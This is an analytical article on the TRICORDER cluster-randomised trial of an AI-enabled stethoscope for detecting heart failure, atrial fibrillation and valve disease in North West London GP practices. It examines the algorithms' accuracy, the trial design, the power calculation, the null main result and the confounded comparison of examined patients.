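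The trial's protocol, by Kelshiker and colleagues, overstates the performance of at least two of the three algorithms when it describes all three as "high and consistent" across outside validation studies. The algorithm for low ejection fraction has performed consistently, but calling its performance high is generous. The evidence doesn't support either description for the valve disease algorithm.

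### From scan clinics to general practice

Most of these studies recruited people a doctor had already sent for a heart scan. TRICORDER's clinicians could use the stethoscope on anyone they chose to examine, including people nobody suspected of having heart disease. As the earlier worked example showed, the positive predictive value falls when fewer of the people tested have the disease, but sensitivity and specificity can change too.

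A study in Ghana shows how much the positive predictive value depends on which patients are tested. *Evaluation of the DAMSUN-HF trial* (Abramov, Cheema and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results in 115 adults with breathlessness or swelling, most of them severely limited by their symptoms. More than a third already had a diagnosis of heart failure. Of those who had a scan, 64 people (59%) had an ejection fraction of 40% or lower, and Eko's algorithm flagged 62 of them, a sensitivity of 97%. Specificity was 76%, almost the same as in the American study, but the positive predictive value was 85%, compared with 20% in the American study.

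Very sick hearts are probably easier to detect, which would help to explain the high sensitivity in Ghana. The device is useful to GPs for finding people who haven't been diagnosed, and their disease may well be milder, so the American figure of 77.5% may be too high for them. Guo and colleagues included people with known heart failure, and 55% of their patients with a low ejection fraction already had a recorded disease of the heart muscle. Bachtiger and colleagues could not tell how many of their patients were new cases.

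Specificity could instead be higher in general practice, because people sent for a scan are more likely to have pacemakers, conduction faults and other abnormalities that mislead the algorithm. In the American study, specificity was 87% in adults aged 50 or under and 71% in those over 70. A practice that used the stethoscope on younger, healthier patients would get false alarms in a smaller share of them, but would also find very little disease. The recordings used to test the valve algorithm also differed from the wider population. Half of Eko's good-quality test recordings had a structural murmur, while a survey cited by Abbaoui and colleagues found moderate-to-severe valve disease in 8.2% of Americans aged 65 to 85.

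The American study differed from ordinary practice because every patient had a reason for a scan and a research team made the recordings. The gap is smaller than it might seem, since primary care had referred 55% of the patients. The best way to close it is to test the algorithm on GPs' own patients and then scan all of them, whatever the algorithm's result. Imperial researchers presented a primary care validation study, *Detection of heart failure with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope in primary care*, at a cardiology congress in August 2025, but the congress listing includes no results.

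### Accuracy in the trial

The stethoscope's performance was a secondary endpoint of TRICORDER, but the abstract by Kelshiker and colleagues gives no sensitivity or specificity. The only figures in public discussion are second-hand. Commenting on StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), Florian Klinglmueller wrote that the Lancet paper reports a sensitivity between 20% and 40% and a specificity above 90%. Klinglmueller called these results "not overwhelming", did not say which figure belonged to which disease, and could not find how the investigators had determined which patients were ill.

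According to the protocol, the investigators planned to compare the AI's results with the diagnoses coded in patients' health records. If they did, a patient with heart failure and a normal ejection fraction whom the algorithm did not flag would count as a missed case, although the algorithm is not designed to detect that type. Suppose 100 patients have heart failure, half of them with a low ejection fraction, and the algorithm performs as it did in the American study. It would flag about 39 of the 50 with a low ejection fraction and, by mistake, about 11 of the other 50. Its sensitivity for heart failure of any type would be only 50%, even though it detected low ejection fraction as accurately as before.

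This would account for a large part of the drop, but not all of it, because a sensitivity of 20% to 40% is lower still. Milder disease or poorer recordings could explain some of the rest. A stricter threshold would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as it did in London. Health records can also be wrong, because a patient who never has a scan can't get a confirmed diagnosis. If GPs were reassured by a negative result and ordered no further tests, some cases the algorithms missed would be absent from the records too, and the measured sensitivity would be too high.

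The investigators sound more confident in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, where Bächtiger said that "the algorithms performed well" and Kelshiker blamed practical barriers for the device's limited impact "despite its diagnostic accuracy". A specificity above 90% would support their confidence, but a sensitivity of 20% to 40% would not, unless most of the shortfall came from the choice of reference standard. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that a blood test or scan showed that two thirds of the people flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it. That implies a positive predictive value of about one third, somewhat better than in London or the United States.

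Klinglmueller also objected that the trial's main outcome, the rate of new diagnoses, is a strange way to judge a diagnostic test. Thomas Lumley, the biostatistician who wrote the StatsChat post, replied that the investigators should probably have chosen a measure of diagnostic accuracy instead.

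## How the trial was designed

In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues set out to test whether more people get a diagnosis when GP practices have the stethoscope. Lumley would have preferred a study of diagnostic accuracy, which measures how often a test is right. An accurate device can fail to increase diagnoses if clinicians don't use it, ignore its results or refer patients to a clinic with no free appointments. The investigators therefore gave the stethoscope to about half of the practices and counted new diagnoses among all patients at both groups of practices.

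### Randomising whole practices

TRICORDER was a cluster-randomised trial. Researchers randomly assigned whole GP practices to the arms of the trial, so all the clinicians and registered patients at a practice were in the same arm. Most drug trials randomise individual patients instead.

Kelshiker and colleagues randomised practices rather than patients because the NHS standardises its clinical, financial and data-handling procedures at practice level. They do not mention that this also has a scientific advantage. If they had randomised patients, the same GP would have had to use the AI stethoscope on one person and an ordinary one on the next, and the training might have changed how that GP examined both. This would have made the two groups more alike and any effect harder to see.

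Local NHS organisations invited the practices. To join, a practice had to treat adults, see patients face to face and be able to order the NT-proBNP blood test. Practice leaders gave written consent. Patients did not have to agree to take part in research, and gave only the verbal consent usual before any physical examination. The Health Research Authority's *TRICORDER* records that an ethics committee approved the study on 20 January 2023. Because the practices volunteered, they may have been keener on new technology than most.

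Between 30 October 2023 and 22 May 2024, an online service called Sealed Envelope randomly assigned the practices to two groups, with an equal chance of joining either. In the abstract, Kelshiker and colleagues report that 96 practices with 701,933 registered patients got the stethoscope and 109 practices with 851,242 patients continued with usual care. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 40% of the time, so it is no cause for suspicion. The protocol doesn't describe any step to balance the groups for practice size or patients' age, so the investigators seem to have relied on the large number of practices to even these out. The average age was 44.5 years in the stethoscope group and 43.5 in the control group, according to Hinze.

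Nobody enrolling a practice could know in advance which group it would join. Everyone knew the groups after assignment, because clinicians would notice a new stethoscope.

### The intracluster correlation

Patients at the same practice tend to be alike because they live in the same area, see the same GPs and depend on the same local clinics for scans. A thousand patients from one practice therefore provide less information about the stethoscope's effect than a thousand patients from many practices.

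The intracluster correlation measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation in an outcome that lies between clusters. At 0, two patients from the same practice are no more alike than two from different practices. At 1, everyone in a practice has the same outcome. Statisticians use it to calculate the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the number of patients a trial needs:

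design effect = 1 + (patients per cluster − 1) × intracluster correlation

Kelshiker and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.01 between patients in the same practice and expected clinicians to examine at least 60 patients a year in each practice. The design effect for 60 patients is 1 + 59 × 0.01, or 1.59, so 6,000 patients across 100 practices provide as much information as about 3,800 independent ones. For a full practice list of 8,500 patients, the same correlation gives a design effect of about 86. Even a small correlation can greatly reduce how much information each patient adds in a large cluster, so adding practices usually helps more than adding patients to each practice.

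The investigators also had to allow for clustering in their analysis. They planned to use a regression model with a separate baseline for each practice, so that it would not treat patients from the same practice as independent.

### What each group received

Practices in the stethoscope group got three to six devices each, according to the trial's registry entry by Kelshiker and colleagues. The research team gave each practice one in-person training session, due within two weeks of randomisation according to a later version of the entry. Practices were also due to get an email every six months with their number of positive results and the shares of patients with those results whom clinicians had referred or treated. Control practices continued to diagnose heart failure using clinical judgement and the NICE pathway.

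The trial tested the AI stethoscope together with training, feedback and a local guideline, so a rise in diagnoses could have come from any of these. To isolate the effect of the algorithms, the investigators would have had to give the control practices the same training and an identical stethoscope with the AI switched off. That design would have tested the algorithms better, but it would have been less useful to an NHS manager deciding whether to buy the software.

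The guideline is a flowchart, which Kelshiker and colleagues supplied with the protocol. It treats patients differently depending on whether the GP already suspects heart failure:

- If the GP suspects heart failure, the patient has an NT-proBNP test whatever the stethoscope's result. If the stethoscope indicates a low ejection fraction and the NT-proBNP level is above 400, the GP refers the patient urgently and starts treatment. Without the positive stethoscope result, a level between 400 and 2,000 leads only to a routine referral.
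- If the GP has little or no suspicion, only a positive stethoscope result leads to a blood test. A level above 400 then leads to urgent referral and treatment.

This limits how the stethoscope could increase the number of diagnoses. If a GP already suspects heart failure and follows the guideline, the patient gets the same blood test with or without the device, and the device mainly speeds up what follows. Extra diagnoses would have to come mostly from patients whose GP did not suspect heart failure, or whose GP would otherwise have skipped the blood test. Skipping it seems to be common, since few of the patients in Lawson and colleagues' study had the test recorded before their diagnosis.

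### Whom clinicians could examine

The protocol sets no entry criteria for individual patients, and clinicians could use the stethoscope on any adult whose chest they thought it appropriate to examine. Digital Health described the trial as involving 12,725 patients with breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs, but the trial did not require symptoms. The guideline's instructions for patients under little or no suspicion show that the investigators expected wider use. The abstract gives 12,725 as the number of examinations, so some people may be counted more than once.

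The confusion may come from the researchers' later advice. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reported in September 2025 that they thought clinicians should use the device only for patients with symptoms of heart problems, not for routine checks. This was a recommendation for future use, not a rule of the trial.

The investigators wanted to see what would happen in ordinary practice, so they let clinicians decide whether to use the stethoscope. They acknowledged in the protocol that this might limit sustained use. A steering committee was due to review the trial six months after the first practice joined. If practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month, the committee could order repeat training, interview clinicians, move stethoscopes to new practices, supply newer versions or connect the system to the electronic health record. Five a month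 is 60 a year, the number the investigators used to plan the trial's size.

### The main outcomes

TRICORDER had two coprimary endpoints, the outcomes by which the investigators planned to judge the trial. One was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses of any type. The other was whether those diagnoses were made in the community, usually after a GP referral, or through a hospital admission.

Kelshiker and colleagues expressed the rate of diagnosis per 1,000 patient-years. One patient followed for one year contributes one patient-year. They divided the rate in the stethoscope group by the rate in the control group to get the incidence rate ratio (IRR), which is 1 when the two rates are equal. If the control practices made 2.0 diagnoses per 1,000 patient-years and the stethoscope practices made 2.5, the IRR would be 1.25, meaning a 25% higher rate in the stethoscope group.

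The place of diagnosis matters because the stethoscope could help patients without changing the total number of diagnoses. Suppose a GP uses it in March to find heart failure in someone who would otherwise have gone to hospital as an emergency in September. The patient counts as one new diagnosis that year either way, but the diagnosis moves from the hospital to the community. Over a longer period, most of the benefit of earlier diagnosis might take this form.

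The main analysis was by intention to treat, which means that the investigators compared everyone according to the group their practice was randomised to, whether or not a clinician used the device on them. A patient registered with a stethoscope practice counted in that group even if she never saw a GP that year. Leaving out practices that rarely used the stethoscope would have lost the main advantage of randomisation, because the investigators would have been comparing the more enthusiastic practices, which may find more heart failure anyway, with all the control practices.

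Intention-to-treat analysis also dilutes any benefit to the patients whom clinicians examined with the AI stethoscope, because it counts them together with the many they did not use it on. The result therefore measures the effect of supplying a practice with stethoscopes, which can be close to zero even if using one on a patient makes a large difference.

On StatsChat, Klinglmueller used a die to illustrate the objection to counting diagnoses. If fewer than 10% of people have a condition, diagnosing everyone who rolls a six would produce more diagnoses and so do better by this measure. The objection is weaker for heart failure than for a condition that a GP can diagnose alone, because patients should have a scan and see a specialist before being diagnosed. But even a useless device could increase the number of correct diagnoses if it prompted GPs to order more blood tests, so a higher rate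 of diagnosis in the stethoscope group would not have shown that the algorithms were picking out the right patients.

The protocol's secondary endpoints included new diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease, costs, diagnostic tests, drug prescriptions and implanted devices such as defibrillators. The investigators also planned to measure how much clinicians used the stethoscope and why, and how many healthy days patients spent at home.

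### Health records instead of study visits

The research team took the results from Discover-NOW, a secure database of GP and hospital records from North West London, and never met the patients. In the database, codes replace names and other direct identifiers. According to NHS Digital's *TRICORDER case study*, it covers more than 2.5 million patients. The investigators planned to link each stethoscope recording to the patient's record there.

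This made it practical to follow more than 1.5 million people. Practices had no trial forms to fill in, and patients were counted even if they were never examined with a stethoscope. The frailest patients tend to drop out when researchers ask them to attend extra appointments, and the appointments can themselves lead to diagnoses.

The trial counted a diagnosis only if someone entered it in the record as a standard code. It would therefore miss a patient still waiting for a scan when the trial ended, or one whose GP described heart failure only in free text. Such gaps affect both groups, so they should not favour either much, but they make a real difference harder to detect. Knowing which group their practice was in could also have affected how GPs coded diagnoses. A GP who had just seen a positive result might have been quicker to enter heart failure as a diagnosis, which would have made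 the stethoscope look better than it was.

### An algorithm for one type of heart failure and a count of every type

The largest flaw in the design is that the main endpoint included a condition the algorithm is not designed to find. Kelshiker and colleagues said they aimed to improve early diagnosis of heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, atrial fibrillation and valve disease, but the main endpoint also included heart failure with a normal ejection fraction.

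Suppose the control practices diagnose 100 people, 50 of them with a low ejection fraction, and the stethoscope raises only those diagnoses, by 27%. An equal number of stethoscope practices would diagnose 63 or 64 people with a low ejection fraction and 50 others, so the total would rise by about 14%. For the total to rise by 27%, low-ejection-fraction diagnoses would have to rise by 54%.

The real dilution might be smaller. When the algorithm wrongly flags someone, the follow-up blood test and scan can still reveal another type of heart failure, and the investigators thought training might make GPs more alert to all types. They also wanted to avoid the time and cost of checking patients' notes by hand, which they would have needed to do because GP records don't reliably record the type of heart failure.

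These are reasonable grounds to use the broad count, but not to rely on it alone. The investigators could have checked the scan results of a random sample of newly diagnosed patients in each group. This would have given a rough estimate of whether diagnoses of the relevant type had risen, with much less work than checking everyone.

The registry entry blurs the same distinction when it states that the stethoscope can detect heart failure "with 92% accuracy". This appears to be the sensitivity Bachtiger and colleagues found for detecting a low ejection fraction when they combined two recordings, while the trial used only one.

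The mismatch does not affect the other two diseases in the same way, because the trial counted diagnoses of roughly the same conditions that their algorithms are designed to detect.

### The power calculation

A trial's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if the true effect has a given size. Kelshiker and colleagues wanted more than 80% power to detect a rise from 0.62 to 0.79 heart failure diagnoses per 1,000 patients a year. They called this a 22% increase, but 0.79 is 27% higher than 0.62. They probably divided the difference, 0.17, by the higher rate instead of the lower one, which gives 22%. The target increase was therefore larger than they described, and the trial would have had less power to detect a true increase of 22%.

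The calculation is also inconsistent. The investigators described the target as a rise from about 17 to 22 diagnoses per practice, but at 0.62 per 1,000, an average practice with 8,500 patients would make only about five diagnoses a year. The figure of 17 was closer to the actual result, since the case counts that Medcalf reports average about 18 per control practice.

It is also unclear which patients the calculation covers, and neither reading comes close to 80% power. The protocol gives 6,000 eligible patients per group, the number clinicians were expected to examine. At 0.62 new diagnoses per 1,000 patients a year, each group would have about four a year, far too few for a useful comparison. The trial instead counted diagnoses among all registered patients, roughly 850,000 per group under the protocol's assumptions. But with an intracluster correlation of 0.01, these would provide only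 as much information as 9,900 independent patients, with about six diagnoses a year.

The problem was probably the intracluster correlation, which Kelshiker and colleagues took from an American trial of AI-read ECGs in 120 primary care teams. In that trial, 1.6% of patients in the usual-care group were diagnosed with low ejection fraction, according to *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*. That is about 26 times the rate assumed for TRICORDER. An intracluster correlation does not transfer well between outcomes that differ so much in frequency. For an outcome with a rate of 0.62 per 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 would mean that the standard deviation of practices' underlying rates was four times the average rate, which is implausible.

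The published calculation is muddled, but the trial was probably large enough, assuming more realistic variation. A standard formula for cluster trials gives 80% power with 100 practices per group, as long as the standard deviation is no more than about 44% of the average.

It is more doubtful that the stethoscope could have had such a large effect. If clinicians in a practice examined 60 patients a year with it, raising the number of diagnoses from 17 to 22 would require one in 12 of those patients to have heart failure that the practice would otherwise have missed that year. Examining more patients would make the target easier to reach, but only if clinicians chose patients at fairly high risk.

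### Changes between the protocol and the published trial

The published trial differs from the plans in several ways.

| | Protocol and registry entry | Published abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Practices | Up to 200 in North West London and North Wales | 205 in the UK |
| Time frame | 18 months in the protocol, 24 in the registry entry | 12 months |
| Place of diagnosis | Ratio of hospital to community diagnoses | Diagnoses analysed by place |
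| Accuracy of the stethoscope | Planned as an additional analysis | Secondary endpoint |
| Costs, treatment and days at home | Secondary endpoints | Not mentioned |

The shorter period could have hidden some benefit, because a patient flagged in the eleventh month might not have been scanned and diagnosed by the twelfth. It probably didn't hide much, since clinicians were using the stethoscope less by then. The protocol allowed the steering committee to stop the trial after 12 months if the groups did not differ meaningfully, but Kelshiker and colleagues do not say in the abstract whether this happened. They had planned to publish some secondary results separately, so the missing outcomes may still appear.

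Kelshiker and colleagues submitted the protocol to a journal in December 2024, almost seven months after the last practice joined, so it is a weaker safeguard against changed plans than an earlier one would have been. However, the ethics summary from January 2023 already lists increasing diagnoses and reducing those made through emergency admission among the trial's aims, so the investigators do not seem to have switched their main outcomes after seeing the results.

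The North Wales practices are almost certainly missing from the published analysis. Betsi Cadwaladr University Health Board's *The TRICORDER collaborative innovation project* describes the plan to recruit in both regions. But the registry entry lists North West London as the only location, even in the version that Kelshiker and colleagues updated in July 2024, after randomisation had ended. The protocol names Discover-NOW as the source of records for London only, while in Wales the patients' own clinicians were to extract overall totals separately. The abstract describes a single NHS database and does not mention Wales. Digital Health placed all 205 practices in north west London, and its 2025 article named Wales as an area where the stethoscope would be introduced later.

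The result therefore probably applies only to North West London. The area is ethnically and economically varied, but we cannot learn from a trial there how the stethoscope would work in a rural practice far from the nearest heart clinic. Kelshiker and colleagues had presented the mix of urban and rural practices as a strength of the design. Medcalf's description of the trial as "on a national scale" is also misleading if every practice was in London.

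### Funding and the manufacturer's role

The National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds research for the NHS, was the main funder. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *AI stethoscope rolled out to GP clinics in north west London* reports that the institute awarded £1.2 million. The British Heart Foundation and Imperial Health Charity also contributed. Kelshiker and colleagues write in the protocol that the funders had no part in designing the study, writing the report or deciding to publish it.

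They also state that Eko was not involved in the trial's design, conduct, analysis, interpretation or reporting, but Peters, the senior investigator, declared that he was an adviser to the company. His co-authors on the protocol declared no competing interests. At the launch, before the trial had produced any results, Bächtiger and Kelshiker described the stethoscope's AI as "clinically effective".

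## What the randomised comparison found

GP practices with the AI stethoscope did not diagnose more heart failure than the control practices. In the trial's abstract, Kelshiker and colleagues report an incidence rate ratio of 0.94 after 12 months (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), which means the rate of new diagnoses was 6% lower in the stethoscope group. Medcalf gives the number of new diagnoses in each group, and the last two rows of the table are calculated from these numbers by division.

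| | Stethoscope practices | Control practices |
|---|---|---|
| Practices | 96 | 109 |
| Registered patients | 701,933 | 851,242 |
| New heart failure diagnoses | 1,342 | 1,984 |
| Diagnoses per 1,000 registered patients | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| Diagnoses per practice | 14.0 | 18.2 |

### What the confidence interval rules out

A trial can only estimate the true effect, because a different random split of the same practices would have given a slightly different ratio. If researchers ran the same trial many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. Values near the middle of an interval fit the data better than values near its ends.

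The interval for heart failure includes 1, the value for no effect, so the result is not statistically significant. If the stethoscope made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one trial in seven.

The upper end of the interval is only 1.02, so a small sample does not explain why the trial found no significant effect. On StatsChat, Lumley called this "evidence against a meaningful benefit" for heart failure detection. If the true ratio were 1.02, about 26 of the 1,342 diagnoses would be extra, or roughly one for every four practices. The investigators had planned to detect what they described as a 22% increase, which would have meant about 300 extra diagnoses.

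The interval also allows for a fall of up to 14%. The 6% gap amounts to about 86 missing diagnoses, and negative results that wrongly reassured GPs are unlikely to explain that many. Even if 1% of the 12,725 examinations were of people who would otherwise have been diagnosed with heart failure that year, about five times the average rate, that is only about 127 people. False reassurance would have had to prevent or delay diagnosis in two thirds of them. Chance and differences between the practices are more plausible explanations.

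### Why the crude ratio is 0.82

Dividing the crude rates, 1.91 by 2.33, gives a ratio of 0.82, whereas the investigators' ratio was 0.94. The ratios can differ because the investigators counted patient-years and used a statistical model, while the crude rates are diagnoses divided by registered patients.

Suppose two practices each start the year with 10,000 patients and diagnose 20 of them with heart failure. At the first, everybody stays all year, giving 10,000 patient-years and a rate of 2.0 per 1,000. At the second, 2,000 patients move away halfway through the year, leaving 9,000 patient-years and a rate of 2.2 per 1,000. The crude ratio is 1, but the ratio based on patient-years is 1.11. Patient-years alone could move TRICORDER's ratio from 0.82 to 0.94 only if patients in the stethoscope group contributed about 13% less time, on average, than patients in the control group.

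A model can also adjust for differences between the groups. If 10 in every 1,000 older patients and 1 in every 1,000 younger patients are diagnosed each year in both groups, a group with 2,000 older and 18,000 younger patients will have 38 diagnoses, while a group with 3,000 older and 17,000 younger patients will have 47. The crude ratio is 0.81, but adjusting for age raises it to 1 because patients of the same age are diagnosed at the same rate in both groups. In TRICORDER, adjusting for average age would probably have lowered the ratio instead, since patients in the stethoscope group were a year older on average.

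Models can also weight practices differently from a simple total. A practice that looks after several nursing homes might add a hundred diagnoses to its group's total. A model that gives each practice its own baseline attributes some of those diagnoses to the practice itself, so one unusual practice has less influence on the result.

In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues planned to use logistic regression, which normally gives an odds ratio, but they reported a rate ratio. The two ratios are almost the same for such a rare outcome, so the change hardly matters. The abstract doesn't give the patient-years or list what the model adjusted for, so it is unclear which of these produced the difference.

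The choice of ratio affects how TRICORDER compares with other trials. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, combined four trials of AI-read ECGs using the number of diagnoses in each group, which gave TRICORDER a ratio of about 0.82. They describe its result as an outlier "in the opposite direction", a description that would fit 0.94 less well. They estimated that AI raised heart failure diagnoses by 22% with TRICORDER included (interval from a 30% fall to a 114% rise) and by 36% without it. Their summary table gives the 36% figure but labels it as the result of all four trials.

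Neither ratio suggests that the stethoscope increased diagnoses. The ratio of 0.94 is a better estimate than the lower crude ratio because it accounts for follow-up time and the grouping of patients by practice.

### More heart failure than the investigators expected

When planning the trial, Kelshiker and colleagues assumed that practices would diagnose 0.62 people per 1,000 each year. The crude rate was almost four times that in the control practices and about three times that in the stethoscope practices. The size of the error is surprising because the assumed rate came from Discover-NOW, the database that later supplied the results.

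The protocol's introduction gives a reason to doubt the figure, because it cites a European rate of 5 new cases per 1,000 adults a year and calls that a likely underestimate. The control practices' rate of 2.33 is still less than half the European rate, but their patients were only 43.5 years old on average, and heart failure is mainly a disease of old age.

The underestimate did not weaken the trial, because more diagnoses make the comparison more precise. The width of the published interval implies that the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of 13%, half the size of the effect the investigators were looking for.

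### Place of diagnosis, atrial fibrillation and valve disease

The second main endpoint was the place of diagnosis. In the abstract, Kelshiker and colleagues report no difference in community or hospital diagnoses, with p values above 0.05, but give no other figures.

If half of all diagnoses came through hospital, a comparison of 1,342 diagnoses with 1,984 would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share to 45%, and a somewhat lower chance after allowing for similarities between patients at the same practice. A large move away from hospital diagnosis is therefore unlikely, but the stethoscope could have helped a few dozen people avoid an emergency admission without the trial detecting it.

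Twelve months is also a short time in which to see such a change, and is half the period set in the trial registration that Syfrah (2023) republished. If a GP finds heart failure in someone who would otherwise have gone to hospital as an emergency 18 months later, the community diagnosis counts in the first year, but the hospital diagnosis it prevented would have come in the second year.

The stethoscope did not significantly increase diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease either, according to Hinze, whose article gives no ratios or intervals for these results. Kelshiker and colleagues leave both results out of their abstract, where they mention the two conditions only to report that clinicians found more of both among patients examined with the stethoscope. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that practices given the stethoscope diagnosed more of both overall.

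### Did the device fail, or did clinicians use it too little?

A result like this has three main explanations. The stethoscope may not help GPs find more heart failure, clinicians may have used it on too few patients, or it may have helped patients in ways the endpoints could not capture.

The investigators favour low use as the explanation. Medcalf's article for Imperial College London attributes the result "primarily" to doctors not using the device consistently. Pillay, a physician-scientist who writes about health innovation, takes the same view more strongly in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, comparing the trial to giving a gifted diagnostician a room and never asking them to see any patients. Dougherty was more cautious, telling Hinze that the result did not necessarily mean the technology had failed.

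Clinicians used the stethoscope on few of the registered patients, at most 1.8%. But the investigators had planned for 6,000 examinations a year in the stethoscope group, and clinicians carried out more than twice as many. According to Pillay, five practices made 34% of the recordings. The other 91 practices would still have averaged about 90 examinations each, compared with the 60 in the plan.

The trial did not randomly assign practices to use the stethoscope a lot or a little, so it can't show that heavier use would have led to more diagnoses. But it can put a limit on how many extra diagnoses the examinations produced. If the stethoscope affected only the patients examined with it, all the extra diagnoses must have come from those 12,725 examinations. The upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to about 26 extra diagnoses, or roughly 2 per 1,000 examinations.

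Low use could have hidden a large benefit, depending on which patients clinicians examined. Suppose that being examined with the stethoscope doubles a patient's chance of being diagnosed with heart failure that year. If the examined patients were at average risk, about 25 would have been diagnosed anyway, and doubling this would raise the total for the whole group by just under 2%, which is too little for the trial to have detected. If they were at five times the average risk, there would be about 127 extra diagnoses and the total would rise by about 9%, which is well outside the interval.

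GPs mostly listen to the hearts of people who are older or have symptoms, so the patients they examined were probably at higher risk than the average person on their lists. Low use could well explain why the trial missed a small benefit, but it less easily explains how the trial could have missed a doubling of diagnoses among the people who most needed checking.

The result is strong evidence that giving practices the stethoscope, with one training session and occasional feedback, does not produce many more heart failure diagnoses within a year. It is weaker evidence about the algorithms' accuracy, because even an accurate algorithm adds no diagnoses if the GP would have ordered the blood test anyway.

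Counting all types of heart failure probably did not hide a large increase in the type the algorithm looks for, which involves a low ejection fraction. If half of the diagnoses were of that type and the stethoscope had no effect on the rest, a 2% rise in the total would mean a 4% rise in that type, still far below the increase the investigators wanted to detect. Nor can such a mismatch explain the lack of a significant increase in atrial fibrillation diagnoses, because there the trial counted the same condition that the algorithm detects. How much weight this reasoning deserves depends on the missing confidence interval.

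The timing of diagnoses also doesn't easily explain the result for the main endpoint. The investigators justified the trial by arguing that GPs see many patients with undiagnosed heart failure before an emergency admission reveals it. If so, the stethoscope practices should have had such patients on their lists from the start. Finding them sooner should have produced a temporary rise in diagnoses in the first 12 months, although patients still waiting for a scan would not yet have been counted.

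Diagnosing a patient in the community a few months earlier changes neither main endpoint, but the patient can start treatment sooner. The trial could therefore have missed a benefit from shorter waits within the year. The investigators could check for this by comparing how soon all patients in each group started heart failure drugs, including those never examined with the stethoscope.

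## Higher diagnosis rates among patients examined with the device

The investigators compared individual patients as well as whole practices. Patients examined with the AI stethoscope received new diagnoses of each of the three conditions more often than similar patients at control practices. The ratios in the table come from the trial's abstract, as quoted by StatsChat. The last two columns are rough estimates calculated from the width of each interval.

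| Condition | IRR | 95% confidence interval | Estimated diagnoses, examined patients | Estimated diagnoses, matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 | 35 | 15 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 | 91 | 26 |
| Valve disease | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 | 35 | 18 |

All three intervals lie above 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. They are also wide, and for heart failure the data are consistent with anything from a rate 28% higher than usual to one more than four times as high.

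The intervals are wide because few patients in this analysis received a diagnosis. When two counts, *a* and *b*, are compared, the squared standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is 1/*a* + 1/*b*. The heart failure interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.31, or 0.094 when squared, and counts of about 35 and 15 would produce both this figure and the ratio. This estimate assumes two groups of equal size with equal follow-up. If the investigators also allowed for similarities between patients at the same practice, the real counts were higher, but the heart failure ratio is still probably based on dozens of diagnoses, whereas the randomised comparison included 3,326.

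Dougherty told Hinze that patients examined with the device were also diagnosed sooner, and Pillay writes that this was true of all three conditions. Neither gives the difference in days. The finding adds little to the ratios, because with the usual methods for measuring time to an event, a group with a higher rate of diagnosis has a shorter time to diagnosis almost by definition.

The investigators call this a per-protocol analysis, which in most trials means an analysis of the people who took the treatment as the protocol required. But in the TRICORDER protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues wrote that they were "not setting any expectations or requirement for use", so a practice that never used its stethoscopes was still following the protocol. Medcalf writes that detection was higher when doctors used the device "as intended", which in this analysis seems to mean only that a clinician used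 it on the patient at least once.

### How the investigators chose the comparison patients

Control practices had no AI stethoscope, so the investigators had to decide which of those practices' 851,242 patients to compare with the people examined with the device. According to Lumley's post on StatsChat, they chose from patients who had had at least one face-to-face consultation, whether or not the GP had listened to the patient's heart or had any reason to.

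From these patients, the investigators selected controls by propensity matching, a method that much the same team had used in their 2023 study of survival after a hospital diagnosis. A propensity score is the estimated chance that someone with a given set of recorded characteristics belongs to the treated group, which here means the patients examined with the device. The method usually works like this:

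1. Researchers put the examined patients and the possible controls into one dataset.
2. They fit a statistical model that predicts, from characteristics such as age, sex and existing illnesses, which of the two groups each person belongs to.
3. The model gives everyone a score between 0 and 1. A 78-year-old woman with high blood pressure and kidney disease might score 0.10, and a healthy 30-year-old man 0.005.
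4. The researchers pair each examined patient with a control who has nearly the same score, and drop the controls left over.
5. They check that the two groups now have a similar average age, a similar share of people with high blood pressure and so on, and then compare their diagnoses.

The two people in a pair can be quite different, because different combinations of characteristics can give the same score. The 78-year-old woman's match could be a 74-year-old man with diabetes. Across thousands of pairs, the two groups should have about the same mix of every characteristic in the model. But matching does nothing to balance a characteristic that the researchers left out, unless it is correlated with one they included.

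The choice of characteristics is therefore important, but Kelshiker and colleagues did not specify it in their published protocol. They planned to study "associations between diagnostic outcomes and use of the AI stethoscope", but the protocol's statistical section does not mention propensity matching. They described the main comparison in much more detail.

In a comment on StatsChat, Klinglmueller quoted the Lancet paper as reporting that examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. If this describes the groups before matching, these are differences that matching is meant to correct. If the differences remained afterwards, the examined patients would have received more diagnoses even with an ordinary stethoscope. Klinglmueller doubted that propensity scores could fully correct for them.

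The analysis also left out about half of the people examined. Lumley reports that the investigators did not have enough information to link them to their health records, so the comparison covered roughly 6,400 of the 12,725 examinations and the same number of controls. Losing half at random would only make the result less precise. But if clinicians entered details more carefully for patients they were worried about, the linked half would contain more people with heart disease than the unlinked half, and the ratio would be too high. The ratio could instead be too low if clinicians skipped the details during their most difficult appointments.

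### Why a doctor's suspicion distorts the comparison

The trial randomly selected which practices got the stethoscope, but clinicians chose, for good reasons, which patients to examine with it. This causes confounding by indication, in which the reason for giving someone a test or treatment also affects the outcome that researchers are measuring.

Suppose two 70-year-old women have the same illnesses in their records. One goes to a control practice about a sore knee. The other goes to a practice with the AI stethoscope because she gets breathless on the stairs, and the GP uses it to listen to her heart. GPs often record symptoms in free text, which a matching model normally can't use, so the two women could have the same propensity score. But the breathless woman is much more likely to be diagnosed with heart failure that year, whichever stethoscope her GP uses.

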